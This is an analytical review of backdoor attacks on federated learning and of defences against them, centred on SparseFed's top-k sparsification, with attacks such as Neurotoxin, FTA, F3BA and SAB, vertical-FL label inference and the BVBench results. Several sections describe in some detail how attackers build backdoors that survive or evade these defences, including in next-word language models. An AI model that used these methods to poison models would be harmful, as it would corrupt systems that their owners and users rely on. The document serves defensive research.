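Panda and colleagues speak of a loss of at most 1%. Their own measurements on CIFAR-10, without any attackers, show a larger loss:

| Defence | Share of parameters changed per round | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90.0% |
| Clipping alone | 100% | 88.0% |
| SparseFed, $k = 50{,}000$ | 0.76% | 87.0% |
| SparseFed, $k = 5{,}000$ | 0.08% | 83.2% |
| SparseFed, $k = 1{,}000$ | 0.02% | 79.8% |
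| Trimmed mean | 100% | 80.8% |
| Bulyan | 100% | 80.4% |

The loss in accuracy is one percentage point only at $k = 50{,}000$, and only compared with clipping alone. Compared with no defence, it is three points. At $k = 1{,}000$ the loss is ten points, about the same as with Bulyan or trimmed mean when the server sets them to expect two attackers per round.

It isn't clear which of these effects on training goes with the 4.6%. The main text gives $k = 1{,}000$ for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST, and describes it as not significantly harming training. The appendix gives $k = 5{,}000$ for most tests on the same datasets. Either way, the 4.6% from the main comparison and the 87% accuracy at $k = 50{,}000$ seem to come from different settings, so they shouldn't be combined.

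Separate evidence suggests that $k = 50{,}000$ also works. In one set of tests with plain gradients, Panda and colleagues considered attackers who had to avoid lowering ordinary accuracy by more than about five points. These attackers got about half of their 500 labels accepted when the server used clipping alone, and about a twentieth when it used SparseFed. A fairly mild version of the defence can therefore be effective, at least when the server clips plain gradients and the attackers have to limit the loss of ordinary accuracy.

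The accuracy figures also give reason to question the comparison with clipping. Panda and colleagues chose a limit of 5 because a limit of 3 lowered accuracy by more than five points, and they didn't think anyone would adopt a defence that reduced accuracy that much. Yet SparseFed lowers it by nearly seven points at $k = 5{,}000$. The stricter limit did weaken the attack, so a fairer test would have allowed clipping the same loss of accuracy. The 100% success rate against clipping alone shows that a loose limit fails against this attack, but it is weaker evidence of what top-k adds to a strict limit.

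They ruled out adding noise for the same reason. On CIFAR-10, noise with a clipping limit of 5 lowered accuracy by at least 12 points. Noise with a limit of 3 stopped most of the attack but lowered accuracy by about 20 points. With SparseFed, the model produced fewer of the attackers' labels and was about ten points more accurate. Sun and colleagues had found that noise did little harm on digits, so the harm evidently depends a great deal on the task.

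### How much of the effect comes from top-k?

Panda and colleagues tried values of $k$ from 1,000 to 400,000, and most stopped the attack. At very small values, the server changes so few parameters that neither the honest clients nor the attackers can teach the model much. The attack also fails at very large values, which is surprising because a server that keeps every entry isn't sparsifying.

The reason is that SparseFed clears the momentum of every entry it applies to the model, so if $k$ equals the number of parameters, it clears all of the momentum in every round. Panda and colleagues tested clipping without sparsification, both with and without momentum. With plain gradients and 200 attackers, the attack succeeded 66% of the time when the server used momentum and 4.6% when it didn't. Removing momentum therefore stopped the attack about as well as SparseFed did, but it also reduced ordinary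 accuracy from 84% to 53%, which is too large a loss for a practical defence.

SparseFed therefore differs from clipping alone both in applying only the largest entries and in clearing their momentum. Some of its advantage may come from clearing the momentum. At $k = 50{,}000$ it clears under 1% of the entries per round, but those entries have the largest stored values, and an attacker's contribution has to be among them to have any effect. Panda and colleagues could have tested this by clearing the momentum of the top $k$ entries while still applying every entry. They write that momentum was useful in practice but that they didn't analyse how it affects robustness.

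SparseFed did better than the other usable defences at every number of attackers tested, but its lead was greatest when there were few. This fits the idea behind the method, because a larger group of colluding clients can push the same unusual parameters hard enough to compete with honest clients' updates.

### An attacker who knows the top k

Panda and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack in which the attackers knew in advance which $k$ entries the server would apply in that round. After each training step, the attackers set every other entry of their update to zero and then scaled the update to the full clipping limit, so that all of its length was in entries that top-k would keep.

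This attack did barely better than the ordinary one. Panda and colleagues conclude that the clipping limit and the small number of available parameters together form a fundamental barrier. They also consider the attacker's knowledge unrealistic, since it would require seeing all the other clients' updates.

The result is good evidence that attackers can't easily teach a model hundreds of unrelated wrong labels by changing only a few thousand parameters that honest clients are also changing. It is weaker evidence about backdoors with a trigger, because the model may need to learn only one association between the trigger and the target class.

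The test also gave the attackers knowledge of only one round at a time, and they didn't plan around the server's store of unused entries. An attacker may not need perfect knowledge. Colluding clients that take part in different rounds can compare the models they receive to see which parameters have been changing, and could then make at least a good guess.

### The Reddit backdoor

One experiment did use a recognisable backdoor. Panda and colleagues repeated Bagdasaryan and colleagues' next-word test on Reddit posts. The attacker wanted the model to complete "people in athens are" with "rude", and used model replacement in a single round near the end of training, with projected gradient descent to stay within a clipping limit of 3. Panda and colleagues compared SparseFed with clipping alone at the same limit.

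With SparseFed, the model learned the backdoor slightly faster than with clipping alone, but lost it considerably sooner once only honest clients were training. Panda and colleagues weren't surprised by the faster learning, because they had reused the value of $k$ from their image tests without adjusting it for a language model. Another possible reason is that honest updates are small late in training, so one large update can supply many of the top $k$ entries.

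Faster removal helps against an attacker who gets only one chance, a reasonable assumption for a single hacked phone. It would help less if the attacker controlled many phones and could renew the backdoor every few rounds, or if the backdoor only had to work briefly, since a phone that downloaded the model before the backdoor was removed might keep using it. Panda and colleagues left it to later work to study in detail how long such backdoors last.

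The SparseFed paper describes this attack as much stronger than its main one because the sentence makes up so little of the training data. This is the edge-case principle of Wang and colleagues. With clipping in place, SparseFed failed to keep an attack out only in the test where this principle applied most clearly.

### Wrong labels are not the same as a trigger

In the image tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST, the attackers chose unrelated images and succeeded if the model mislabelled them. Success didn't give the attackers a trigger, which is a pattern they could add to any other image to make the model mislabel it.

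The FEMNIST attack is closer to a backdoor, and Panda and colleagues call it a semantic one. But they accept that it isn't stealthy. Anyone who checked the model's accuracy on each digit would notice that it read every seven as a one. They also tried a version that confused fours with nines, which SparseFed held to 6.7%, compared with about 2% for sevens and ones in the same test.

These choices probably made SparseFed look better than it would against a typical backdoor. Many honest clients hold correctly labelled sevens, and their updates counteract the attack in every round. For CIFAR-10, honest clients hold many correctly labelled images similar to the 500 chosen ones, though not those images themselves. Honest updates would do much less to counteract a backdoor triggered by a patch of pixels that appears in no honest client's data.

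The tests show only that SparseFed, with a well-chosen clipping limit, greatly weakens attacks that conflict with honest participants' data. Later tests with triggers were less favourable. In *FTA* (2023), two of the attacks tested on Tiny ImageNet got past SparseFed. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023), which treats SparseFed as a defence not specifically designed against backdoors, reports that another trigger attack did too.

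## Can attackers build backdoors that survive sparsification?

When a server applies only the largest entries of an update, an attacker can place its backdoor in parameters that honest clients rarely change. Honest training then seldom overwrites the backdoor, but the server is also less likely to apply it. Alternatively, the attacker can build the backdoor from parameters that honest clients are already changing, so that the server applies the malicious changes along with the honest ones. Researchers have tried both approaches against SparseFed, and both at least partly succeeded.

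### Neurotoxin

Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Neurotoxin*, wanted a backdoor that would last after the attacker had left. (Ashwinee Panda was also the first author of SparseFed.) Backdoors fade when honest clients change the parameters that hold them, so Neurotoxin avoids the parameters that honest clients change most. The attacker

1. takes the joint model's latest change $g$ as a guess at what honest clients will do next,
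2. finds the set $S$ of positions where $g$ has its largest entries, usually the top 1% to 5%,
3. trains on its poisoned data, setting the gradient to zero at every position in $S$ at each step.

This adds one line of code to an existing attack. The attacker loses little, because a small share of an honest gradient's entries accounts for most of its norm.

The main tests used next-word prediction on Reddit, with 8,000 clients and ten per round. One attacker took part in each of 40 rounds and then left. The server clipped every update at the tightest limit that didn't harm ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues define a backdoor's lifespan as the number of rounds after the attack during which its accuracy stays above 50%. One backdoor was meant to make the model finish sentences such as "people in Athens are" with an insult. Its lifespan was 67 rounds with Neurotoxin and 11 with the ordinary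 attack. The ordinary attack's backdoor had vanished completely after 24 rounds, while Neurotoxin's still worked some of the time after 170.

Neurotoxin helped less when the ordinary attack already worked well. When the attack ran for 100 rounds and used sentences about roads in particular countries, the backdoor lasted 173 rounds with Neurotoxin and 159 without it. On GPT-2, a larger language model, backdoors were so easy to plant and so slow to fade that Neurotoxin made little difference. It helped most with triggers that honest clients often type. When the trigger was a single common word, the backdoor lasted 122 rounds instead of 32.

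Avoiding too many parameters makes the backdoor fade sooner. After 80 rounds of attack on the first set of sentences, the ordinary backdoor lasted 44 rounds. It lasted 197 rounds when the attacker avoided the top 5% of entries, but only 49 when the attacker avoided the top 25%, and 6 at 45%. The backdoor evidently depends on some parameters that honest clients change a fair amount, but not on the ones they change most.

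Zhang and colleagues also measured how sharply the loss on backdoored inputs curves as the model's parameters change. On CIFAR-10, the largest curvature was 210 with Neurotoxin and 899 with the ordinary attack, so later training should disturb Neurotoxin's backdoor less. Neurotoxin's backdoor lasted 405 rounds in that test, compared with 116 for the ordinary attack.

### Neurotoxin against SparseFed

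Zhang and colleagues point out that SparseFed seems close to an ideal defence against Neurotoxin, because it applies only the top entries, which Neurotoxin avoids. They tested the two together on Reddit and found that SparseFed reduced the attack, "but not entirely". Neurotoxin's backdoor still outlasted the ordinary one under the same defence. They show the result only as curves and don't give $k$, so we can't tell how much of the attack survived.

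They don't explain why any of the backdoor survived, but the two algorithms suggest some reasons. Neurotoxin restricts the positions of the attacker's entries but not their size. Honest participants' entries in those positions are small, but the attacker can use its whole clipping allowance there.

Error feedback may also help the attacker. If other updates don't cancel an entry, it builds up in SparseFed's store of unapplied updates until the server applies it, and honest clients do little to cancel changes to parameters they rarely update.

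SparseFed also affects what the attacker can see, because it changes the joint model in only $k$ positions per round. From the latest change, the attacker learns which entries the server has just applied and nothing about the others. The server has just emptied its store for the applied entries, so they are less likely to reach the next top $k$ unless honest clients send large updates to them again. The attacker therefore loses little by avoiding them.

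Top-k may also protect a backdoor once it is in the model. If honest clients make only small changes to a parameter, their corrections to it also take a long time to reach the top $k$. Zhang and colleagues' tests with noise are consistent with this. Adding a little noise to every parameter cut Neurotoxin's lifespan from 70 rounds to 41, and the ordinary backdoor's from 17 to 13. The noise changes the parameters that honest clients leave alone, which top-k mostly leaves unchanged.

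These reasons are all conjecture. To test them, someone would have to record which of the attacker's entries the server applied and repeat the attack with the store switched off.

### FTA

FTA, the 2023 attack from the previous section, is designed to make the malicious update resemble an honest one. Its trigger makes an image resemble the target class in the network's internal features, so the network can reuse most of what it already does to recognise that class. With a patch in the corner of the image, the network would have to learn to detect a new feature and connect it to the target class.

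The attacker trains a second network, the generator $g$, to produce a different faint pattern for each image $x$:

$$T(x) = x + g(x), \qquad \lVert g(x) \rVert_2 \le \varepsilon$$

The limit $\varepsilon$ keeps the pattern hard to see. Whenever the attacker takes part, it first holds the joint model fixed and trains the generator until the model assigns the altered images to the target class. It then holds the generator fixed and trains the model on a mix of ordinary and altered images.

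*FTA* reports a test of its attack against SparseFed on Tiny ImageNet. The server picked ten of 2,000 clients per round, always including one attacker. The attack began at the start of training. FTA's success rate reached 90% by round 150, while Neurotoxin's fluctuated between 22% and 36% and the older attacks in the comparison failed. SparseFed can therefore stop some attacks that use a trigger, even when a tenth of the clients in each round are malicious.

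According to the paper, top-$k$ can't filter out FTA because FTA probably changes the same entries as honest updates. The evidence for this is indirect. Under plain averaging, FTA's updates were more similar to honest ones than an ordinary attack's were, and the altered images had much the same internal features as real images of the target class. But two updates can be similar overall without sharing their largest entries. A direct test would count how many of FTA's entries reached the top $k$.

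SparseFed also tested an adaptive attack that sent only entries top-k would keep, and it failed. FTA probably does better because its task is easier. The attackers in SparseFed had to teach the model hundreds of unrelated wrong labels, while FTA changes the trigger until the model needs to learn very little. Sharing parameters with honest clients could therefore plausibly work for FTA, even though it failed for random labels.

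FTA's success rate may also include images that would have fooled the model without poisoning. The generator searches for small changes that push the current model towards the target class, which is also how attackers make adversarial examples. Applying the same kind of generator to a model trained without attackers would show how much the poisoning adds to the success rate.

Backdoors from attackers who resemble honest clients fade sooner, because honest clients keep changing the parameters that the backdoor uses. In a test on Tiny ImageNet with plain averaging and no defence, the attackers stopped after at most 100 rounds. After 500 rounds, FTA's success rate was 37%, about 45 points below Neurotoxin's, although FTA got past SparseFed more easily.

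### F3BA

The other trigger attack that got past SparseFed in 2023 was F3BA, from *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*. Its attacker edits some of the model's weights directly before training. It gives each weight a score based on its current value $w_t$ and its value in the previous model, $w_{t-1}$:

$$s = (w_t - w_{t-1})\,w_t$$

In each layer, the attacker picks the lowest-scoring weights, about 1% in convolutional layers and 0.1% in fully connected ones. The attacker then flips their signs where this strengthens the network's response to the trigger, and adjusts the trigger to strengthen the response further. Ordinary training on poisoned data then links that response to the target class.

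The attack chooses the weights with the lowest scores, which are large negative numbers and belong to sizeable weights that are moving towards zero. This differs from Neurotoxin, although the paper makes the two sound alike by describing the chosen weights as the least important for the main task. For example, a weight of 0.5 that has just fallen by 0.1 scores −0.05. Flipping it to −0.5 changes it by −1.0, a large step in the direction the joint model was already moving. Honest clients may therefore help this entry reach the top $k$. The paper has an alternative rule that picks weights with small values and small changes, but uses it mainly against defences that remove extreme values.

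A supplementary table gives the results against SparseFed, with 20 clients, four of them malicious:

| Round | CIFAR-10: main-task accuracy | CIFAR-10: attack success rate | Tiny ImageNet: main-task accuracy | Tiny ImageNet: attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 44.7% | 76.8% | 1.8% | 9.6% |
| 50 | 49.6% | 90.5% | 4.8% | 49.6% |
| 75 | 54.4% | 99.3% | 8.1% | 87.2% |
| 100 | 57.7% | 99.8% | 11.1% | 82.8% |

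The paper conjectures that top-k can't exclude all the parameters the backdoor needs, because the attack's updates aren't necessarily small. This is consistent with the scoring rule, which tends to select parameters with the largest weights or updates, according to the paper's appendix.

With plain averaging and no attackers, the same networks reached main-task accuracies of 71.7% on CIFAR-10 and 37.8% on Tiny ImageNet. The Tiny ImageNet model trained with SparseFed had learned little of its main task when the test ended, so the result doesn't show whether the backdoor would survive full training.

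F3BA's 99.8% success rate against SparseFed came from a test in which a fifth of the clients were malicious, a large share. In a separate test without any defence, four of 100 clients were malicious and the server picked 40 clients per round. F3BA's success rate on CIFAR-10 was 75% after 100 rounds. The comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that the share of malicious clients can matter more than whether the server uses SparseFed.

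### SAB and random sparsification

Xu, Xu and Zhang (2024), in *SAB*, combined Neurotoxin's idea with a trigger that covers the whole image. A network hides a text string in the image by slightly changing its pixels, which people are unlikely to notice. The attacker doesn't send the largest 5% of the gradient's entries, then sets a random 20% of its update to zero.

Xu and colleagues took the idea for the last step, Sparse-update, from a defence in which clients send only part of their updates, and found that it made their backdoor more effective. They suggest that sending partial updates stops the model from fitting the trigger too closely, and that a trigger spread over the whole image can lose some entries and still work. On CIFAR-10, with one attacker among the ten clients per round, the backdoor still worked 90% of the time at round 1,000, long after the attack had ended, compared with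 78% for an ordinary patch.

SAB can survive mild random sparsification, but this is little evidence that it would survive top-k sparsification such as SparseFed. Sparse-update discards entries at random, regardless of size, and keeps four-fifths of them, while SparseFed typically applies less than 1%. Xu and colleagues also found that their backdoor became noticeably weaker when they discarded more than 20% of entries.

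### Why the results differ from SparseFed's own

The next table compares the tests with the main one by Panda and colleagues. (A dash means that no figure is available.)

| Attack | Dataset | $k$ | Clipping limit | Malicious clients | Rounds | Attack success rate under SparseFed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random wrong labels | CIFAR-10 | 1,000 (main text) | 5 | About 2 of 100 per round | 2,400 | 4.6% |
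| Neurotoxin | Reddit | – | Tightest harmless limit | 1 of 10 per round | – | Reduced, but not to zero |
| Neurotoxin | Tiny ImageNet | – | – | 1 of 10 per round | 150 | 22–36% |
| FTA | Tiny ImageNet | – | – | 1 of 10 per round | 150 | 90% |
| F3BA | CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | – | 4 of 20 in total | 100 | 99.8% |
| F3BA | Tiny ImageNet | 400,000 | – | 4 of 20 in total | 100 | 82.8% |

The attackers' share of each round is probably one of the main differences. Averaging leaves a fiftieth of the entry submitted by two colluding clients among 100, but a tenth of the entry submitted by one client among ten. The second is five times as large, so it can reach the top $k$ much more easily. Panda and colleagues also ran tests with ten clients per round, but an attacker took part in only about one round in ten, and all clients had similar data.

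The clipping limit could matter just as much, since SparseFed needs one close to the length of honest updates. In *FTA*'s experiments, honest updates at round 10 had a length of about 1.2 on handwritten characters and 0.3 on Fashion-MNIST. If the server had used SparseFed's usual limit of 5, an attacker could have sent updates about 4 times as long as honest ones on handwritten characters and 17 times as long on Fashion-MNIST. A loose limit probably doesn't fully explain FTA's success, though, because FTA also did better than the other attacks against a form of clipping that resets the limit in every round to roughly the average length of the updates.

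The value of $k$ seems less likely to explain the conflict. The server updated nearly 4% of the roughly 11 million parameters per round in the network that F3BA attacked on Tiny ImageNet, far more than in the main SparseFed test. But Panda and colleagues also tried $k$ = 400,000 on a smaller network, and most of the values they tested stopped their attack. Some of that protection came from clearing momentum, however, which a reimplementation might omit. *FTA*'s description of SparseFed mentions clipping, averaging and top-k, but not the store or momentum.

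The attackers' goals also differ, and honest participants' data contradict random wrong labels more directly than they contradict a trigger. This can't be the whole reason either, since SparseFed stopped the older trigger attacks in the same test where FTA got past it. The attacks that got through had adapted to the joint model by choosing their parameters, their trigger or both.

Training length could favour either the attacker or the defence. The FTA and F3BA attacks began at the start of training, when honest updates are large and push the same parameters, which should make it harder for an attacker to reach the top $k$. But their success rates were measured while the attackers were still taking part, so they don't show how long the backdoors would last under SparseFed after the attackers left. Panda and colleagues trained for much longer, but their attackers also stayed throughout.

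The later results show that top-k doesn't stop backdoors in general, but it might still stop the same attacks with 2% malicious clients and a carefully chosen clipping limit. To find out, researchers could run FTA and F3BA in the original SparseFed set-up, changing one setting at a time.

### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Newer studies still use Neurotoxin as a standard attack, but they don't always include sparsification among the defences. *SPA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares its own attack with Neurotoxin and four others against six defences, none of which uses top-k. The SPA attack trains the model to give images with the trigger the same internal features as images of the target class. Like FTA, it also adapts the trigger to the current joint model.

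In their test, the attacker controlled one of 100 clients, and the server selected it only about ten times in the last 100 of 2,100 rounds. On CIFAR-10 without a defence, SPA succeeded 99.9% of the time and Neurotoxin 64%. Against Multi-Krum, which averages only updates that lie close to others, Neurotoxin's success rate fell to 0.2%, while SPA's stayed above 99%. If SPA passes this filter because its updates resemble honest ones, they may also have their largest entries in many of the same positions, and top-k would then do little to stop them. This is a guess, because similarity between whole updates is only indirect evidence about their largest entries.

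*FedSurrogate* (2026) also tests Neurotoxin, on handwritten digits, but doesn't include a top-k defence. The attack succeeded 99.9% of the time under plain averaging, but less than 1% of the time against several defences, including FoolsGold and FLAME (which groups similar updates and discards outliers). Two other recent defences, FLShield and SPMC, didn't reduce the success rate. FoolsGold and FLAME compare individual updates, so unlike SparseFed's top-k step, they don't work with secure aggregation.

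## Does sparsification protect vertical federated learning?

SparseFed restricts what attackers can contribute to the model, whereas sparsifying the gradients that the active party returns in vertical training restricts only what attackers receive. The first experiments suggested that sparsifying the returned gradients weakens backdoors without reducing accuracy. Later tests, including one by some of the same researchers, were much less favourable.

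### The first experiments

Liu, Yi and Chen tried three defences against their own gradient-replacement attack. The first gave the active party a trainable layer of 32 units, which stopped the attack on MNIST but not on NUS-WIDE. The layer also raised main-task accuracy on MNIST from 95.7% to 97.1% and hardly changed it on NUS-WIDE.

They then added random noise to the returned gradients on NUS-WIDE, while keeping the trainable layers. Noise with a variance above 0.05 clearly weakened the backdoor, but it also lowered main-task accuracy. Clipping the gradients was less effective than adding noise.

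Sparsification did better. The researchers tested several drop rates, with and without trainable layers, and concluded that sparsification weakened the backdoor without harming the main task. They recommended using trainable layers and adding sparsification for further protection.

This evidence is thin because the results appear only as curves, with no number for how much of the backdoor remained, and the attacker didn't adapt to the defence. In support of sparsification, Liu, Yi and Chen cite *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, a 2019 paper by Zhu, Liu and Han, but that paper is about reconstructing private training data from gradients. Reconstructing data requires fine detail in the gradients, while a backdoor attacker only has to train on them, so a defence against data leakage may do little against a backdoor.

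### What sparsification can hide

Suppose the active party has no trainable layers, so the returned gradient has one entry per class and only the true class's entry is negative. That entry has size $1 - s_y$, where $s_y$ is the probability the model gave to the true class. Since the probabilities add up to 1,

$$1 - s_y = \sum_{j \neq y} s_j \;\ge\; \max_{j \neq y} s_j$$

The entry that reveals the label is therefore the largest in absolute value, or tied for largest. If the gradient is (0.2, −0.5, 0.3) and the active party keeps only the largest entry, it sends (0, −0.5, 0), and the attacker can still see that the label is class two.

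Top-k can hide a sample's label only by dropping every entry of its gradient. This can happen if the active party ranks all the entries in a batch together. A batch of 64 samples with five classes has 320 entries, and a drop rate of 99% leaves three. The attacker then learns at most three labels from that batch, for samples the model gets badly wrong. But training passes over the data many times, and different samples may keep entries on each pass, so an attacker could collect more labels over time.

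When the active party has trainable layers, attackers compare the directions or lengths of gradients instead. Sparsifying a single gradient $g$ needn't change its direction much, because

$$\cos\big(g,\, \mathrm{top}_k(g)\big) = \frac{\lVert \mathrm{top}_k(g) \rVert}{\lVert g \rVert}$$

If the entries that survive sparsification hold 90% of the gradient's squared length, the cosine similarity between the sparsified and original gradients is about 0.95. Here too, the attacker loses most when the active party drops whole gradients.

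Gradient replacement needs only one useful gradient from a sample of the target class. Under heavy sparsification, that sample's gradient will often be all zeros, and the attack as published would then replace the poisoned samples' gradients with zeros. This may explain why sparsification worked in the first experiments. An attacker who expected sparsification could reuse the last non-zero gradient. The attacker could also choose a larger amplification factor, because they amplify the gradient after the active party has sparsified it.

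Error feedback makes less sense in vertical training than in horizontal training, where each stored entry belongs to a parameter that is updated every round. Here, an entry belongs to one sample's embedding, and the next batch contains other samples. The active party could hold the entry until the same sample comes up again, but the model will have changed by then. Liu, Yi and Chen don't explain how the active party matched stored entries to later batches.

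### The batch-level study

Some vertical systems encrypt the gradients for individual samples. A passive party can still compute with the encrypted gradients, but it sees only the resulting gradient for its own network's parameters, averaged over a batch. *Batch Label Inference and Replacement Attacks in Black-Boxed Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2021) showed that this encryption doesn't protect the labels.

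For the last layer of the attacker's network, the averaged gradient $Q$ is a product of two matrices:

$$Q = UA$$

Here $A$ contains the layer's inputs, which the attacker knows, and $U$ contains the hidden gradients for individual samples. If the batch has $B$ samples and the layer has $M$ inputs, the attacker has $M$ equations in $B$ unknowns for each class. It can solve them exactly if $B$ is no larger than the rank of $A$, which is at most $M$. With 32 inputs, it could recover every label in a batch of up to 32 samples. For larger batches, the attacker guesses the labels and the active party's embeddings, calculates the gradient they would produce, and adjusts the guesses until that gradient matches the real one. On CIFAR-10, this method recovered 97.7% of the labels with batches of 128 and 89.3% with batches of 2,048.

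Gradient replacement also works under encryption, because the attacker can swap and multiply encrypted gradients without reading them.

As a defence, Liu, Zou and colleagues proposed disguising the labels. The active party trains a small network to turn each true label into a mixture of other labels, and a second network to recover the true label from the mixture. The active party then trains the model on the mixtures and converts the finished model's predictions back into real classes. The first network has to mix labels because the backdoor still works if it only swaps them between classes.

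They compared this with noise and sparsification on CIFAR-10. Each cell in the table shows the share of labels the attacker inferred correctly, followed by main-task accuracy.

| Source of the attacker's information | No defence | Noise | Sparsification | Disguised labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged batch gradients | 89.3% / 81.5% | 14.4% / 46.9% | 87.4% / 18.2% | 24.7% / 80.3% |
| Gradients for single samples | 100% / 83.1% | 49.1% / 83.2% | 0.6% / 10.0% | 0.0% / 80.5% |
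| Trained network and 40 labelled samples | 69.8% / 81.1% | 30.6% / 51.7% | 37.0% / 54.3% | 64.2% / 79.7% |

Sparsification ruined the model and still left the labels exposed to the batch-level attack. It seems to have stopped the attack on single-sample gradients, which is surprising because top-k keeps the most revealing entries. But main-task accuracy in that test was 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes, so the result doesn't show whether sparsification would protect a usable system. Disguising the labels worked much better, except against an attacker with its own labelled samples, who can use them to learn how the model's outputs relate to the real classes.

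Liu, Zou and colleagues then tested sparsification against the backdoor attack, with drop rates from 99% to 99.9%. They again show the results as curves, and say sparsification left backdoor accuracy high and main-task accuracy low. Higher drop rates did reduce backdoor accuracy, but they also greatly reduced main-task accuracy. Disguised labels reduced backdoor accuracy about as far as the other defences could and kept main-task accuracy high. The pattern was similar on CIFAR-100 when three passive parties attacked together, each adding one pixel of the trigger.

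This contradicts the earlier finding that sparsification is harmless to the main task, even though Yang Liu is the first author of both papers and both use the same trigger on NUS-WIDE. Differences in set-up could matter. In the later paper, the attacker knew ten samples of the target class, and the active party had no trainable layers. That paper describes sparsification only by its drop rate, so the active party may have discarded the small entries instead of storing them. If so, 99% or more of the entries were permanently lost, and a loss of accuracy would be unsurprising.

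### VFLAIR

Zou, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *VFLAIR*, compared eight defences against eleven attacks, one of which was gradient replacement. They combined attack success $A$ and main-task accuracy $P$ into a single score,

$$\frac{1}{1 + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}A^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(P - P^*)^2}}$$

where $P^*$ is the accuracy without any defence. A perfect defence scores 1. A defence that does nothing against an attack with 100% success scores 0.586.

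On MNIST, sparsification scored highest of the eight defences against label inference (0.858) but lowest against the backdoor. At its best drop rate, it scored 0.719 against the backdoor, equivalent to the attack succeeding 55% of the time with no loss of accuracy. The best defence scored 0.908, equivalent to a 14% success rate with no loss of accuracy. Sparsification also scored lowest against the backdoor on NUS-WIDE, at 0.646 compared with 0.733 for the best defence. Noise scored close to the best defence on both datasets.

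On CIFAR-10, sparsification scored about 0.89 against the backdoor at every drop rate, probably because the attack hardly worked on that dataset. A different defence scored 0.916 there at a setting so weak that it had little effect elsewhere.

Zou and colleagues suggest that sparsification fails against the backdoor because it preserves the largest gradient entries, which train the network to respond to the trigger. Sparsification did work against label inference, perhaps partly because they ran those attacks separately from training. A trained model produces tiny gradients for most samples, so top-k can drop many of them completely.

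VFLAIR isn't an independent check on the batch-level study, because Tianyuan Zou and Yang Liu worked on both. Its highest-scoring defence, which limits how much an embedding reveals about the label, also came from Zou's earlier work. VFLAIR still supports one piece of advice from the first experiments, because systems with a trainable layer at the active party were generally less vulnerable than those without one.

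### Attacks that sparsification can't reach

An attacker can use returned gradients to infer labels and to train its network to respond to a trigger in the input, but many attacks don't use them for either purpose.

Zhao and colleagues classified nine attacks by where the attacker gets labels. Three infer labels from gradients, including VILLAIN and Xuan and colleagues' BadVFL. Another three use embeddings, including Naseri and colleagues' BadVFL. The remaining three assume that the attacker already has enough labelled samples. Five of the nine put the trigger in the embedding. Only Xuan and colleagues' BadVFL and LFBA infer labels from gradients and also put the trigger in the input.

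An embedding trigger works without the returned gradients. The attacker adds it to the embeddings of samples that it believes belong to the target class, and the top model learns to associate the trigger with that class when the active party trains it. This training uses complete gradients, because the active party sparsifies only the copy it sends back. Sparsification might make it harder for the attacker to find samples from the target class, but it doesn't change the trigger or how the top model learns it.

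The noise test by Lee and colleagues, whose attack infers labels without the returned gradients, offers some evidence for this. The pattern they found on CIFAR-10 also held on MNIST, where noise cut VILLAIN's success rate from 53% to under 1% but reduced their own attack's rate only from 95% to 87%. The results on Fashion-MNIST were similar. They didn't test sparsification, but it also alters the returned gradients, so it can't disrupt label inference that doesn't use them.

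They also write that the server can add this noise without significantly affecting ordinary accuracy. That was true on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 58% to 48% under their attack and to 33% under VILLAIN.

### BVBench: the attacks under common conditions

Most of these studies split ordinary images between imaginary parties, and each chose its own networks and training settings. In August 2026, Zhao and colleagues released BVBench, a benchmark that runs nine attacks and eight defences in one common set-up. It uses five datasets whose features divide more naturally between parties:

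| Dataset | Kind of data | Parties | Classes | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | Images | 16 | 4 | 3,927 |
| KU-HAR | Tabular | 2 | 18 | 20,750 |
| PTB-XL | Sequences and tables | 3 | 5 | 16,244 |
| Vehicle | Tabular | 2 | 3 | 78,823 |
| NUS-WIDE | Tabular | 5 | 2 | 269,648 |

BVBench measures main-task accuracy with the macro-F1 score, which averages the F1 scores of all classes with equal weight. A class's F1 score combines the share of its members that the model finds with the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct.

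Even a model that ignores the trigger has an average attack success rate of $1/C$, where $C$ is the number of classes. This baseline is 50% on NUS-WIDE and under 6% on KU-HAR. Zhao and colleagues count every triggered input that the model assigns to the target class, including inputs that already belong there, and average the results over all possible target classes. The model assigns each input to one class, so each input counts as a success for one of the $C$ possible targets.

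BVBench also includes CIFAR-10, for comparison with the original papers. VILLAIN scored 9.99% against a baseline of 10%, so its backdoor didn't work at all, although its own paper reported 99%. Naseri and colleagues' BadVFL scored 15%, and Xuan and colleagues' BadVFL scored 57%. Zhao and colleagues attribute such gaps to BVBench's common settings, since even a change of optimiser or one more layer can change the result. VILLAIN's inventors, for instance, used a different network and optimiser and a learning rate ten times as high. BVBench may therefore understate what an attacker could achieve by tuning its attack to the system.

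Results were unstable in other ways too. The success rate of an attack called BAEVFL fell from 100% to zero within two passes over the Vehicle data, then returned to 100% two passes later. When the quality of its inferred labels fell by 20%, LFBA's success rate dropped by more than 25 percentage points on datasets where it normally worked. On the Satellite data, nearly every attack succeeded most often when it targeted the most common class.

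Some attacks remained strong. BackSplitVFL succeeded between 72% and 100% of the time on all five realistic datasets. LMP reached 96% on Vehicle and nearly 100% on NUS-WIDE. Both put their trigger in the embedding and start with several labelled samples of the target class, so neither needs gradients to find labels.

Zhao and colleagues also write that if the active party kept the task secret, an attacker would have to group similar samples without knowing what the groups mean, train a separate trigger for each group, and discover what each trigger does once the model is in use. None of the nine attacks works this way. When Zhao and colleagues extended existing attacks to several targets at once, the triggers tended to interfere with each other, and success on the rarer classes often collapsed.

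### BVBench: gradient pruning

Gradient pruning is BVBench's name for sparsifying the returned gradients. The table gives averages over all nine attacks:

| Dataset | Baseline | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, pruning | Main-task accuracy, no defence | Main-task accuracy, pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 25.0% | 37.33% | 34.57% | 63.73% | 60.30% |
| KU-HAR | 5.6% | 20.48% | 20.11% | 62.81% | 58.87% |
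| PTB-XL | 20.0% | 49.48% | 39.28% | 41.86% | 35.58% |
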